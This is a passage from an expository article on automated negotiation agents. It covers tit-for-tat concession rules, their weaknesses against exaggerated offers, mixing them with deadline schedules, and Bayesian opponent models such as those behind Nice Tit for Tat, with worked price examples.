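Lee and Chang proved that the problem is general. If the other side never takes back a concession, and the imitator's window γ is longer than the delay it would use under the relative rule, the imitator concedes more under the averaged rule. The proof covers every round from 2(γ + 1) on, which is round 8 for a window of 3. In the example, the averaged price is already lower in round 5.

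### The midpoint theorem

Lee and Chang's main result is that when a seller uses the relative rule in a negotiation over price alone, the seller's offer reaches the midpoint of the two opening offers before the buyer's does, regardless of the buyer's strategy.

The proof asks how high the buyer has to go to bring the seller down to the midpoint. Setting a(k) equal to (a(1) + b(1))/2 in the formula above gives

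b(k − 1) = 2 · a(2) · b(1) / (a(1) + b(1))

In the example this is $145. By the time the buyer has added $45 to its opening offer, the seller has come down by $100. Had the seller started imitating from $300 instead of $290, the figure would be $150, the harmonic mean of the two opening offers. The harmonic mean is below the midpoint by (a(1) − b(1))² / (2 · (a(1) + b(1))), which is positive whenever the openings differ, so the seller always reaches the midpoint first. Any cut the seller makes before it starts imitating lowers the buyer's figure further. The theorem holds for longer delays, and Lee and Chang extend it to the averaged rule against a buyer who never lowers its offer.

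If the imitator is the buyer, the result reverses. The buyer's offer reaches the midpoint after the seller's does, so any deal is below the midpoint and favors the imitator. This always holds when the seller makes the first offer in each round. When the buyer goes first, it holds only if the buyer raises its offer by less than (a(1) − b(1))² / (4 · b(1)) before it begins to imitate, where a is now the imitating buyer and b the seller. With openings of $100 and $300, the buyer's offer must stay below $133 until then.

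With the roles in the worked example reversed, the buyer opens at $100, moves to $110 and then imitates a seller who starts at $300 and drops $10 a round. They settle at $180 in round 14, after the seller has given up $120 and the buyer $80. The buyer gains from the relative rule in both versions because the rule favors the party that wants a lower number.

That makes the outcome depend on how the parties express their offers. Suppose the product in the original example has a list price of $400, and the parties negotiate over the discount. The seller's offers of $300 and $290 become discounts of $100 and $110, while the buyer asks for a discount of $300, then $290, and so on. The offers are the same, but the seller now wants the lower number. When the buyer gives up $10 of discount, the seller adds less than $4. They agree on a discount of $180, which is a price of $220, compared with $171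 under the same rule before. The absolute rule avoids this because a difference of $10 is the same in prices and in discounts.

### From prices to whole packages

Faratin and colleagues' formulas handle one issue at a time. A seller who receives a better price offer responds on price, even if the buyer would prefer faster delivery. Lee and Chang propose two ways to allow for trade-offs. An agent can compute an offer on each issue, add up what the resulting package is worth to itself, and then choose any package worth about the same. Or it can apply the formula directly to the packages' total utilities.

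In the second approach, the relative rule is always bad for the imitator. An agent's own demands are worth a lot to it and the other side's early offers very little, so, like the seller in the price example, it shrinks a large number in proportion to changes in a small one. Lee and Chang prove that the rule is bad for the imitator in negotiations where the two parties' utilities always add up to 1. If each side opens by demanding 0.8 for itself, the imitator has come down to 0.5 by the time the other side's offer has risen from 0.2 to 0.32, so it has conceded 0.30 in return for 0.12.

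The absolute rule keeps the exchange equal when the parties' utilities add up to 1, but not when their priorities differ. Lee and Chang see this as an opportunity, because each side can look for packages in which it gives up little and earns a large concession in return.

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) uses a utility-based version of the absolute rule. Until the agent has received two proposals, it generates 10,000 random packages and proposes the one with the highest utility for itself. After that, it measures how much the other side's last two proposals differ in utility for the agent, shifts its target by that amount and picks the package nearest the target from another 10,000 random packages.

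### Exaggerated opening offers

The absolute rule's fairness in the worked example rests on the buyer's opening offer. Its steps cancel too. Adding them up gives

a(k) = a(2) − (b(k − 1) − b(1))

so the seller comes down by exactly the total the buyer has conceded since its first offer, by whatever route. The seller's price plus the buyer's latest offer always equals a(2) + b(1), which is $390 in the example, and the two meet near half of that.

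Since b(1) is part of the sum, a buyer can lower the final price by lowering its first offer. Suppose the buyer opens at $40, goes to $100 in the next round and then adds $10 a round as before. The seller treats the jump as a $60 concession and drops from $290 to $230. The two sides agree on $170 in round 9, two rounds sooner than the $200 deal with the honest opening. The buyer gains $30, half the exaggeration.

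The relative rule does much worse. The same jump multiplies the seller's price by 40/100, which gives $116. That is below the seller's reservation value of $150, so the seller offers $150 in round 3, the first round in which it imitates. Lee and Chang warn that an exaggerated opening undermines every rule in the family, including the absolute one.

In Axelrod's game, tit-for-tat can fall behind its partner by at most one unanswered defection. The bargaining versions lack that protection because they respond only to changes in the other side's offers. An extreme first offer is not a change, so the imitator does not retaliate. When the other side then retreats from that offer, the imitator rewards the retreat as if it were generous. The limits guarantee the imitator only its reservation value.

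According to Sierra and colleagues, a negotiator can easily find out whether it faces tit-for-tat by making a few random offers and watching the replies. By then the opening offers have been made, and an imitator answers a later retreat by retreating equally far, until it reaches the top of its range. For example, a seller with an upper limit of $300 is asking $290 when the buyer, who opened at $100, drops to $40. The absolute rule calls for a price of $350, but the limit holds the seller to $300. When the buyer returns to $100, the seller takes off the full $60 and asks for $240, which is $50 less than before the buyer's retreat.

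A seller can partly protect itself against an extreme first offer. If the buyer opens at $40, a seller who wants to end at $200 can open at $360, which makes $200 the midpoint. This works only if $360 is within the seller's range and the buyer doesn't walk away. The seller could also ignore the buyer's first step and measure concessions from the second offer, though a buyer who expects this can make two extreme offers instead of one.

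### Later repairs

Bahrammirzaee, Chohra and Madani (2013), in *An Adaptive Approach for Decision Making Tactics in Automated Negotiation*, rebuilt the imitative rules around percentage change. They report that their version makes agents more prudent than the 1998 rules when information is incomplete. But percentages also unbalanced the relative rule, so any repair of this kind depends on the amount from which the percentage is calculated. If that amount is the $200 gap between the opening offers, the buyer's $10 concession is 5%, and a 5% concession by the seller is also $10. Both parties can compute this, but an exaggerated opening offer widens the gap and still shifts the midpoint.

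Another change limits retaliation. *Online Learning of Aggregate Knowledge about Non-linear Preferences* simulated customers who used a "monotone" tit-for-tat to bargain with a shop. This version can never produce a bid with worse utility than the last. If "worse" means worse for the shop, the customer holds its position when the original rules would make it withdraw a concession. Two monotone imitators could not push each other back to their opening demands after a misunderstanding. But an opponent without this restriction could take back a concession and still keep the one it had received in return.

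The software library NegMAS includes an adjustable version, *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*, which measures concessions by changes in its own utility and keeps no opponent model. A "kindness" setting of zero gives standard tit-for-tat. A positive value makes the agent concede faster, much as the program in the coin experiment returned one coin more than it received, and a negative value makes it concede more slowly. The agent can make an initial concession of any size, so it need not wait for the other side to move first. Another setting makes it raise its demands to punish a partner who does not seem to concede. An optional random element can only raise its demands above the level that imitation sets. This makes the agent less predictable but, like Lee and Chang's choice of sign, does not help it out of a stalemate.

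These settings change how strongly an agent reacts to a concession, but the agent still measures that concession from the other side's own offers. Baarslag and colleagues gave their agent a separate target, the estimated Nash point, which depends on what the parties value. Much other work stopped copying steps altogether. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) reviews the 25 years after the 1998 paper and finds that modern methods mostly keep a time-based schedule and adjust its β in response to the opponent. One of these methods checks whether the other side's concessions are speeding up, slowing down or holding steady, and adjusts its own schedule accordingly.

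## Combining imitation with a deadline

None of the three imitation formulas depends on time, so two imitators who have stopped conceding will keep repeating their offers until the deadline. They can miss a deal even if the buyer would pay up to $25 and the seller would accept as little as $15. Two negotiators who follow schedules with the same deadline avoid this, because each reaches its reservation value at the deadline.

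Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva ran into the problem when they simulated bargaining between tit-for-tat agents in *Non-Monotonic-Offers Bargaining Protocol*. They added a tie-breaker that stopped an agent from repeating the same offer for more than a set number of periods. The more common remedy is to make each offer depend partly on the time left before the deadline.

### A weighted sum

Faratin and colleagues let a negotiator work out one offer from its schedule and another by imitation, and then combine them:

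next offer = w · (scheduled offer) + (1 − w) · (imitative offer)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the deadline schedule counts. If a seller would ask for $24 under the schedule and $20 under imitation, and counts the schedule three times as heavily, w is 0.75 and the seller asks for $23. The weights can differ from issue to issue, so a supplier could mostly follow the schedule on price and mostly imitate on delivery. A mixture can also contain more than two rules, as long as the weights add up to 1.

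The 1998 experiments by Faratin and colleagues covered only agents that each followed a single rule. *Determining Successful Negotiation Strategies*, by Matos, Sierra and Jennings, tested mixtures of rules by letting them evolve. In each generation, 100 buyers negotiated with 100 sellers over three issues, and a genetic algorithm bred the next generation from the more successful agents. Each agent could mix six rules: Boulware, conceder, a rule that concedes more as the exchange of offers gets longer, and the three forms of tit-for-tat. An agent's score was its utility from the deal, minus its utility from a reference deal that treated both sides equally, minus a penalty for every message.

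The populations settled on similar mixtures whatever weights they started from. The three forms of tit-for-tat together carried between 43% and 51% of the weight on each issue, and no single rule carried more than 28%. Buyers with mixtures averaged −0.26 when deadlines were short and −0.27 when they were long. Buyers who used only a conceder schedule averaged −0.26 under short deadlines and −0.41 under long ones. Those who used only one form of tit-for-tat averaged between −0.23 and −0.29 under short deadlines and between −0.42 and −0.43 under long ones. The rule based on the length of the exchange did better than the mixtures under short deadlines, averaging −0.05, but fell to −0.36 under long ones.

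### Weights that shift towards the clock

A negotiator can wait for the other side to concede only while there is plenty of time left. Faratin and colleagues therefore let the weights change during the negotiation, so that offers gradually come to depend on the time remaining rather than on imitation.

Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan (2021), in *Solver Agent*, give a simple version for a robot that bargains with people. With t as the fraction of the time that has passed, the robot's target utility is

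target = t² · (scheduled utility) + (1 − t²) · (imitative utility)

The time-based part has a quarter of the weight at the halfway point, half when 71% of the time has gone, and all of it at the deadline. The imitative part starts from the utility of the robot's own last offer and subtracts a share of the other side's recent concessions, with the newest counting most. This share grows with time. In a later version of the robot, which Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, it rises from half the concession at the start to all of it at the deadline.

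As the deadline approaches, the robot imitates concessions more fully but gives imitation less weight. Multiplying these two factors gives its immediate response to a concession, which is 50% of the concession's size at the start, peaks at 59% a third of the way through and falls to zero at the deadline. In the 2026 study, 66 people negotiated with two versions of the robot, but both versions used the same weights, so the results don't show whether these weights are better than fixed ones.

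### A retreat that neither rule calls for

In *Monotonic Mixing of Decision Strategies for Agent-based Bargaining*, Richter, Klusch and Kowalczyk showed that a weighted sum can make a negotiator take back a concession even when the other side has just made one. Their example uses equal weights and the absolute rule, which copies the size of the other side's latest concession. The seller asked for $30 and the buyer offered $10. The seller then came down to $20 and, a round later, to $19.

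| Buyer's turn | Seller's latest offer | Buyer's schedule | Buyer's imitation | Buyer's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15.50 |
| 2 | 19 | 12 | 15.50 + 1 = 16.50 | 14.25 |

The seller has conceded another dollar, and the buyer responds by lowering its offer by $1.25. Either rule alone would have raised the offer, the schedule from $11 to $12 and pure imitation from $20 to $21.

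The trouble is that the imitative part starts from the buyer's last actual offer of $15.50, which is a mixture, and not from the $20 that imitation itself proposed. The schedule had already pulled that $20 down once, and on turn 2 it pulls the result down again. Subtracting the buyer's last offer from both sides of the formula makes this visible:

change in offer = w · (scheduled offer − last offer) + (1 − w) · (seller's latest concession)

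The first term is negative whenever imitation has raised the buyer's offer above its schedule. With equal weights, the buyer lowers its offer if that excess is larger than the seller's latest concession. On turn 2, the buyer's offer is $3.50 above schedule and the seller has conceded only $1, so the buyer lowers its offer.

The mixture also returns a concession only temporarily. The seller's $10 cut immediately adds $5 to the buyer's offer, but only $2.50 of that remains a turn later, and $1.25 the turn after that. If the seller is imitating too, it will partly copy the buyer's retreat, and the buyer may then copy the seller's. Richter and colleagues found that outcomes became very sensitive to the settings. In one negotiation over two issues, changing a seller's weight on one issue from 0.10 to 0.12 shifted both parties' final utility by 0.1.

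The robot's formula has the same weakness, because its imitative part also starts from its last actual offer. Suppose that halfway through a negotiation, the robot's last offer was worth 0.70 to it, its schedule sets a target of 0.80, and the person has just improved their offer by 0.02. With the 2026 settings and no allowance for facial expressions, the robot's new target is 0.714, so it asks for more. This could harm negotiations with people. Keskin and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that people expect a pleasant move in return for theirs and may change their attitude drastically if they do not get one.

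### Two repairs

The simplest fix is to stop the buyer from going below its last offer. In the example, the buyer would then repeat $15.50. If its schedule and the seller's price each keep moving by $1 a round, it would make the same offer three more times before raising it to $15.75. Richter and colleagues warn that a long run of identical offers may drive the other side away. They propose two other methods that avoid the retreat by changing what goes into the mixture.

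The first gives each imitative rule a separate thread, which records what that rule would have offered if the negotiator had used it alone. The rule then builds on its own last proposal. On turn 2 it starts from $20, adds the seller's $1 and proposes $21, so the buyer offers 0.5 · 12 + 0.5 · 21 = $16.50.

The second mixes concessions instead of offers:

next offer = last offer + w · (step in the schedule) + (1 − w) · (imitative step)

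The schedule's step is the difference between its last two proposals, and the imitative step is the difference between the buyer's last actual offer and the offer imitation proposes. On turn 2 both steps are $1, so the buyer again offers $16.50. With fixed weights and the absolute rule, the two methods give the same offers as long as no proposal reaches a limit. They can differ under the relative rule, where the size of a step depends on the offer it starts from.

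Richter and colleagues proved a theorem about each method. Both assume that the schedule never withdraws a concession and that the imitative rule withdraws one only if the other side does. Time-based schedules and the usual forms of tit-for-tat meet these conditions, but a rule tied to a resource that can grow again, such as the number of other bidders, may not.

The theorem for separate threads guarantees that a negotiator with fixed weights never retreats, because each part of the sum is at least as generous as it was on the previous turn. The guarantee doesn't hold if the weights change. For example, if the buyer's weight on the clock jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 on turn 2, its offer becomes 0.8 · 12 + 0.2 · 21 = $13.80, a bigger retreat than the original one.

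The theorem for mixed concessions holds even when the weights change. Every step is zero or more, so a weighted sum of steps is never a retreat. With the same jump to 0.8, the buyer still offers $16.50.

Neither method prevents retreats if the other side retreats first, because an imitative rule also copies retreats. A negotiator can prevent this by limiting the imitative part alone, so that it never offers less than it did before.

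### How often mixtures retreat, and what the repairs gain

Richter and colleagues first measured how common the problem was when a buyer with a price range of $10 to $25 negotiated with a seller with a range of $15 to $30. Both had the same deadline, and each combined one schedule with one form of tit-for-tat at various fixed weights. The table shows the percentage of negotiations in which offers moved backwards under the original method. The percentage ranges cover different combinations of weights and roles.

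| Schedules of the two parties | Absolute rule | Relative rule | Largest swing in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conceder | 0–23% | 4–22% | 0.09 |
| One conceder, one Boulware | 30–100% | 48–100% | 0.55 |
| Both Boulware | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The formula for the change in offer suggests why opposite schedules cause the most trouble. When a Boulware negotiator faces a conceder, it copies the conceder's large early concessions and gets far ahead of its own schedule, which has barely moved. Once the conceder has no large concessions left to make, the schedule pulls the Boulware negotiator back.

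A second experiment added another issue and compared each party's total utility under the original mixture, the version that forbids retreats, and the two repairs. Both parties did better with the repairs in many of the combinations tested, most clearly when the buyer's schedules were Boulware. In some others, the repairs moved utility from a party that had profited from retreating to the party that had not retreated. The choice of method made little difference when both sides had similar schedules. The two parties always used the same method, so the experiment doesn't show how a negotiator with a repaired mixture would do against one without a repair.

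*New Mechanisms for Mixing Time- and Behaviour-Dependent Tactics in Negotiation Strategies* (Richter and Kowalczyk, 2008) reports that the two repair methods earned more on average than the version that forbids retreats, but raised the risk of ending without an agreement in some scenarios.

One likely reason is that the repairs weaken the pull towards the deadline schedule. For example, a buyer with a range of $10 to $25, equal weights and a linear schedule of ten steps might face a seller who asks for $20 and never moves. The seller makes no concessions for the buyer to copy, so under either repair the buyer makes only half of each scheduled step and finishes at $17.50, without a deal. Under the original method, the same pull that causes unintended retreats also raises the buyer's offers when they lag behind the schedule. They would reach $23.50 by the deadline, so the buyer accepts the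 $20 along the way.

Shifting the weights towards the clock solves this for only one of the repairs. With the robot's t² weights and separate threads, the clock has all the weight at the end, so the buyer reaches $25, though it may retreat on the way. With mixed concessions, the buyer never retreats, but it makes its early steps at very low weights and never catches up, finishing at about $15.80. A designer who chooses mixed concessions therefore needs another way to handle the last few rounds, such as Nice Tit for Tat's rule for accepting offers when time is short.

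### Retreating for a reason

A negotiator may also have good reason to retreat, most obviously when the deal's value changes. Winoto and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a stock forecast before the market opens. The forecast loses value as the day goes on, so a buyer who has already offered nearly its full value will soon be offering more than it is worth. If the rules forbid retreats, that buyer can only break off the talks.

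They tested this in simulations of up to 99 periods, during which the deal became more valuable to buyers and more costly to sellers. The agents used tit-for-tat, several other reactive strategies or random concessions. When the rules allowed retreats, every negotiation ended in a deal, compared with 65% when they did not, and the average combined gain was 9.62 instead of 8.37. The design favored this result, because both sides' valuations always met at $100 near the end, and a negotiator stuck at its valuation counted as a breakdown. Still, the simulations show that banning retreats can prevent deals when valuations change.

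Retreating as a bluff led to fewer deals. In a related simulation, sellers who raised their prices at random to hurry the buyer reached a deal 93% of the time, compared with 98% for sellers who raised prices only when their own valuation required it. The average gain was almost the same. Winoto and colleagues add that the other side may take a retreat as a lack of seriousness and leave, and that a party under little time pressure could use retreats to threaten or mislead.

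The optional limit on the imitative part would rule out retaliation, because retaliation is also a retreat. Monotone tit-for-tat has the same drawback. Without the limit, both repairs remove the retreats that the seller did not provoke, but still let the buyer retaliate.

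## Tit-for-tat with a model of the other side's preferences

Adding a schedule helps imitators reach a deal before the deadline, though not necessarily a good one. If the buyer and the supplier imitate each other issue by issue, they settle near the middle on price and delivery, even though €2,000 and one week would be better for both of them. To reach that deal, the buyer has to concede on price and hold firm on delivery, while the supplier does the opposite. A rule that answers a move on delivery with another move on delivery will not produce this trade.

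A reciprocator can get around this by splitting the decision in two. Tit-for-tat sets how much utility to ask for next. An opponent model then picks the offer the other side should like best from all those worth that much to the agent. A wrong model does little harm, because every candidate is worth the same to the agent.

### Estimating priorities from offers

Negotiators seldom reveal what they want, so the agent has to infer it from their offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, note that a negotiation usually has only 5 to 30 moves and that a single offer gives away little. They make up for the lack of evidence with assumptions:

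- The other side's utility is a weighted sum over the issues. On each issue it prefers low values, high values or one value in between, and its utility falls in a straight line away from the favorite.
- The ranking of the issues fixes their weights. With n issues, the one with rank r has weight 2r/(n(n + 1)), where the least important issue has rank 1.
- The other side opens with its best offer and then gives up about 0.05 per round, so its offer t rounds after the opening should be worth 1 − 0.05t to it.

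Each possible combination of ranking and preferences is a hypothesis. The agent gives every hypothesis the same starting probability unless it knows something about the other side beforehand. When an offer arrives, the agent works out what that offer would be worth to the other side under each hypothesis and multiplies the hypothesis's probability by

exp(−(expected utility − utility under the hypothesis)² / (2σ²))

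It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The constant σ (sigma) sets how far the agent expects offers to stray from the assumed pace.

Suppose the buyer knows that the supplier wants a high price and slow delivery, but not which of the two matters more. The supplier opens with €2,000 and three weeks, which is its best deal under either hypothesis and so reveals nothing about the weights. Its next offer is €2,000 and two weeks, and the expected utility is 0.95. With σ at 0.15, the update goes as follows:

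| Hypothesis | Weight on price, delivery | Offer's utility to supplier | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price matters more | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 81% |
| Delivery matters more | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 19% |

The supplier gave way on delivery first, so delivery probably matters less to it. How confident the buyer should be in that conclusion depends on σ. After this one offer, the first hypothesis has a probability of only 59% if σ is 0.3, but more than 99.9% if σ is 0.05. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too much certainty about the other side's pace can lead to wrong results.

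The buyer in the running example cares so much more about delivery than price that it would offer a high price for fast delivery under either hypothesis. The update matters more to a buyer who cares equally about both issues. For that buyer, €2,000 with delivery in one week and €1,000 with delivery in three weeks are both worth 0.50. Before the update, the two deals' estimated values to the supplier are equal. Afterwards the estimated values are 0.60 and 0.40, so the buyer proposes the first deal. Its actual value to the supplier is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for the second.

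Ten issues can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, before counting the preferences within each issue. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore add a faster version that updates each issue's weight and preferences separately, treating its current estimates for the other issues as correct.

They tested the model in an agent that does not play tit-for-tat. The agent keeps its own utility steady while it can still improve the offer for the other side, and otherwise concedes by a fixed amount. In a negotiation over a service contract, the agent earned 0.83 and its opponent 0.76. When ABMP, a program that uses only its own preferences, took the agent's place, the two sides earned 0.64 and 0.56. They tested the faster version on a harder negotiation, with ten issues and more than seven million possible deals. Its offers stayed close to the Pareto frontier, but no closer than those of Trade-Off, the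 program that makes its offers resemble the ones it receives. Without prior knowledge of the subject, the faster version also took some large steps that hurt both sides.

### Mirroring a step in both utilities

*The Benefits of Opponent Models in Negotiation* (Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, 2009) combines tit-for-tat with a learned model of the other side's preferences. An agent that can estimate the other side's utility can tell a concession from a fortunate or an unfortunate step. It can also mirror the step in both utilities at once, giving up as much as the other side gave up and passing on as much as it gained from the other side's step.

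The supplier keeps its price at €2,000 and cuts delivery from three weeks to two, which lowers its own utility by 0.15 and raises the buyer's by 0.35. The buyer responds with the same loss to itself and gain to the supplier by raising its offer from €1,000 to €1,500 while still asking for delivery in one week. Each side has conceded something that matters little to itself and a lot to the other, which issue-by-issue imitation would not have produced.

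An unfortunate step is an offer that leaves both parties worse off than the previous one. Mirroring it literally makes no sense, because that would hurt both parties again. With a model of the other side's preferences, the agent can recognize such a step as a probable mistake and look for a reply nearer the Pareto frontier.

The drawback is that the agent now relies on the model to judge the other side's steps. If the model is wrong about the supplier's priorities, the agent may punish a concession or reward a selfish step. Hindriks and Jonker also helped design Nice Tit for Tat, which competed in 2011 and measures the other side's steps only by the agent's own utility.

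### How Nice Tit for Tat chooses an offer

Baarslag and colleagues start from the simplest way to combine tit-for-tat with a preference model, in which the agent gives up as much of its own utility as it has gained and uses the model only to pick the offer. They reject this as "far too nice". If the other side's first offer is worth 0 to the agent, the agent lowers its demand from 1 by as much as the other side's offers rise from 0, and they meet at 0.5, even though both parties could have had much more in many of the competition's test cases.

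Nice Tit for Tat matches progress towards a destination instead. Let x₀ be what the other side's opening offer was worth to the agent, x what its latest offer is worth, and N what the estimated Nash point is worth. The agent's next demand is

1 − (1 − N) · (x − x₀)/(N − x₀)

Suppose the other side's opening offer was worth 0.2 to the agent, its current offer is worth 0.62, and the Nash point is worth 0.8. The other side has moved 0.42 of the 0.60 between its opening offer and the Nash point, or 70% of the way. The agent then moves 70% of the way from its own opening demand of 1.0 to the Nash point and asks for 0.86, giving up 0.14 in return for a gain of 0.42. An agent that matched the full 0.42 would next ask for 0.58, so it would accept the current offer of 0.62.

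Against the absolute rule, an opponent that exaggerates its opening demand gains half the amount by which it exaggerates. Under the Nash rule, an opponent that opens with an extreme demand and then retreats gets faster concessions but the same deal, provided the opening has not distorted the agent's estimate of the Nash point. For example, if the opening offer is worth 0 to the agent instead of 0.2, the agent asks for about 0.845 instead of 0.86 when the offer reaches 0.62, but the two sides still meet at 0.8.

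The agent uses its model of the other side's preferences to choose an offer that meets its demand. In the running example, the Nash point of €2,000 and one week is worth 0.70 to the buyer. A supplier that has moved from three weeks to two at €2,000 has raised the value of its offer to the buyer from 0 to 0.35, halfway to the Nash point. The buyer therefore asks for 0.85. Two offers would give it that much: €1,000 and ten days, worth only 0.06 to the supplier, and €1,500 and one week, worth 0.35. The buyer makes the second offer, which also mirrors the supplier's step.

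### When to accept

Nice Tit for Tat uses an acceptance rule called ACcombi, which *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) defines. The agent accepts the standing offer if its own next offer would be no better for it. After a set time T, close to the deadline, it also accepts any offer that reaches a threshold based on what the other side has offered so far.

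The threshold comes in three versions. Two are based on the offers received over a period as long as the time remaining. If nine seconds are left, the agent uses either the best or the average of the offers from the last nine seconds. The third and strictest version uses the best offer of the whole negotiation, which can leave the agent without a deal. If the other side once offered 0.74 and has since dropped to 0.70, the agent lets the deadline pass unless the other side offers 0.74 again.

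Without a late rule of this kind, a reciprocator facing a hardliner would never reach a deal. The hardliner hasn't moved toward the Nash point, so the agent keeps demanding 1.0. But an offer that never changes passes all three tests, because it equals both the best and the average of the earlier offers. If the hardliner has offered 0.2 throughout, the agent demands 1.0 until T and then accepts the 0.2. The agent gets more than the 0 it would get from a breakdown, and the hardliner gets everything it asked for.

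### When the model is wrong

Because Nice Tit for Tat aims for the Nash point, its model helps set the agent's own demand, which gives the model more influence than a choice among equally good offers would. Estimating the Nash point too low has different consequences from estimating it too high. Suppose again that the other side offers 0.62 and the true Nash point is worth 0.8. If the agent puts the Nash point at 0.6, the offer already looks better than that, so the agent accepts and loses the 0.18 it could still have gained.

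If the agent puts the Nash point at 0.95, it asks for about 0.97. Even when the other side offers 0.8, the agent still asks for 0.96. The late acceptance rule may still produce a deal at 0.8, provided the other side has not left by then. Overestimating the Nash point therefore causes delay and risks a breakdown, whereas an underestimate gives utility away directly.

The model can infer the wrong priorities even when the supplier isn't trying to deceive the buyer, because it assumes a steady pace of concession. Suppose the supplier offers €2,000 and two weeks and then keeps repeating that offer. With the settings used above, the probability that price matters more to the supplier rises from 81% to 98% by the fourth time the buyer receives the offer, then falls to 14% by the tenth, although the supplier's priorities haven't changed. It falls because the model by then predicts an offer worth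 only 0.50 to the supplier, and the repeated offer is worth closer to 0.50 if the supplier cares more about delivery.

That flaw is awkward for a reciprocal strategy because two reciprocators each concede only when the other does, so neither is likely to keep to a steady pace. In principle, Hindriks and Tykhonov's method can use concession schedules other than the 0.05 one, but the agent has to guess which applies. They also suggest that an agent could switch to a Boulware schedule and wait for an acceptable offer if its probabilities stay roughly equal, as they would against someone bidding at random.

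A supplier could also deliberately exploit the model by cutting its price first while insisting on three-week delivery. An offer of €1,500 and three weeks reverses the figures in the table and puts 81% on delivery. If the buyer becomes convinced, its estimate of the Nash point moves from €2,000 and one week to €2,000 and ten and a half days. The buyer thinks this deal gives the supplier 0.50, but it actually gives the supplier 0.775, up from 0.70, and leaves the buyer with 0.525.

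The same bluff backfires against the buyer who cares equally about both issues. Trying to please the supplier, that buyer offers €1,000 and three weeks, which is worth 0.30 to the supplier. Without the bluff, the buyer would have offered €2,000 and one week, worth 0.70. A bluffer therefore also needs some idea of the other side's preferences. The 2008 experiments don't show how often such bluffs would succeed, because the opponent in all of them was Trade-Off, which does not bluff.

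### A more cautious reciprocator

In *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?*, Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues (2021) designed an agent that uses its model only after collecting enough evidence. For the first third of the negotiation it explores, refusing every offer. It then plays tit-for-tat without the model until it has received 5% of all possible deals as offers. In a test case about a trip to Amsterdam, with 3,024 possible deals, that means 152 different offers.

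Once the agent has received enough offers to estimate the other side's preferences, it proposes the deal with the highest estimated product of the two sides' utilities, among those that meet its current target. If it still has too few offers after 90% of the time has passed, it looks for deals that share as many terms as possible with the best offer it has received. In the last 0.1% of the time, it proposes that best offer back or accepts anything at least as good.

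The tit-for-tat part reacts to batches of 25 offers. In each batch, the agent takes the fifth of the offers with the highest utility to itself and finds their median utility. If this median is higher than in every earlier batch, the agent lowers its target by the amount of the improvement, up to 0.03. Unlike the averaged rule of Faratin and colleagues, this rule does smooth out erratic offers, but it is slow. Lowering the target from 1.0 to 0.8 takes at least seven batches, or 175 offers from the other side. That suits programs that exchange offers many times a second, but the rule would hardly react in a negotiation of 30 moves.

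The rule is also less forgiving than tit-for-tat. The published algorithm caps concessions at 0.03 but does not cap retaliation. Suppose the best median so far is 0.50 and the agent's target is 0.90. If the next batch has a median of 0.40, the target rises by the full 0.10, to 1.0. When the other side returns to 0.50, it only matches its previous best, so the target stays at 1.0. This stops an opponent from profiting by retreating and coming back, a trick that works against the 1998 formulas. It also means that a party who retreats by mistake has to offer more than ever before to get the target lowered.

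The agent models its opponent by counting how often each value appears in the other side's offers and treating the most frequent values as the preferred ones. It estimates the issue weights by comparing successive batches of offers with a statistical test. If the other side seems to have conceded on some issue, the issues whose pattern has not changed gain weight. This method does not use the steady 0.05, but Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues point out that an opponent that repeats the same offers makes the repeated values look more important than they are. They reduce the effect by raising each count to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one-half, for example, a value with a count of 16 would score twice as high as one with a count of 4, instead of four times as high.

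In a trial against four other programs, batches of 25 led to deals slightly closer to the Nash point than batches of 50 or 75, with average distances of 0.050, 0.057 and 0.056. The agent's average utility was 0.80 in each case. No experiment paired the tit-for-tat rule with a different opponent model, or the opponent model with a different rule, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

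### Asking, listening and doing without a model

Negotiators who use language can ask about each other's priorities as well as infer them from offers. *ASTRA* (2025) describes an agent that combines reciprocity with an opponent model and asks early about the other side's preferences. It then checks the answers against the offers and revises its estimate as the conversation continues. If the answer is unclear, the agent assumes that the other side's preferences are the opposite of its own. In the running example, the buyer would assume that the supplier cares most about price, which happens to be right. If both sides cared most about delivery, the agent would start out expecting a trade that the other side does not want.

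*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps the Bayesian framework of Hindriks and Tykhonov and uses a large language model to add evidence from what the parties say. Its analysis of the offers still assumes that the opponent makes concessions. Remarks could help most where that assumption fails. If a supplier keeps repeating €2,000 and two weeks, its offers give a numerical model no new evidence, but a sincere comment that the price is fixed and the date flexible would show that the supplier cares more about the price.

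Another response is to estimate the other side's way of bidding as well as its preferences. *ChargingBoul* (2025) presents an agent that does both within a single negotiation, though it does not play tit-for-tat. The agent updates a frequency count with every offer and uses the result to help decide when to concede later. An agent that can tell a slow bidder from a fast one has less reason to read slowness as a sign of different priorities.

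An agent can also reciprocate without an opponent model. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* extends one such strategy to more than two parties. In the two-party version, the agent ranks all possible deals by its own utility and works down the list, proposing a new deal only if the other side has proposed at least as many different deals as it has. Repeating an offer doesn't win a concession from this agent, and bluffing about priorities can't mislead it because it doesn't model them. But a new offer counts as a cooperative move even if it is worse for both sides than the last one, and the agent doesn't try to work out which of its own offers the other side would prefer.

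## How reciprocal strategies score against programs and people

A reciprocal strategy's score depends heavily on its opponents, because it bases its concessions on theirs. The score also depends on how researchers count negotiations that end without a deal. Reciprocal strategies have beaten former competition winners in some tests and come last in others.

### One issue, nine tactics

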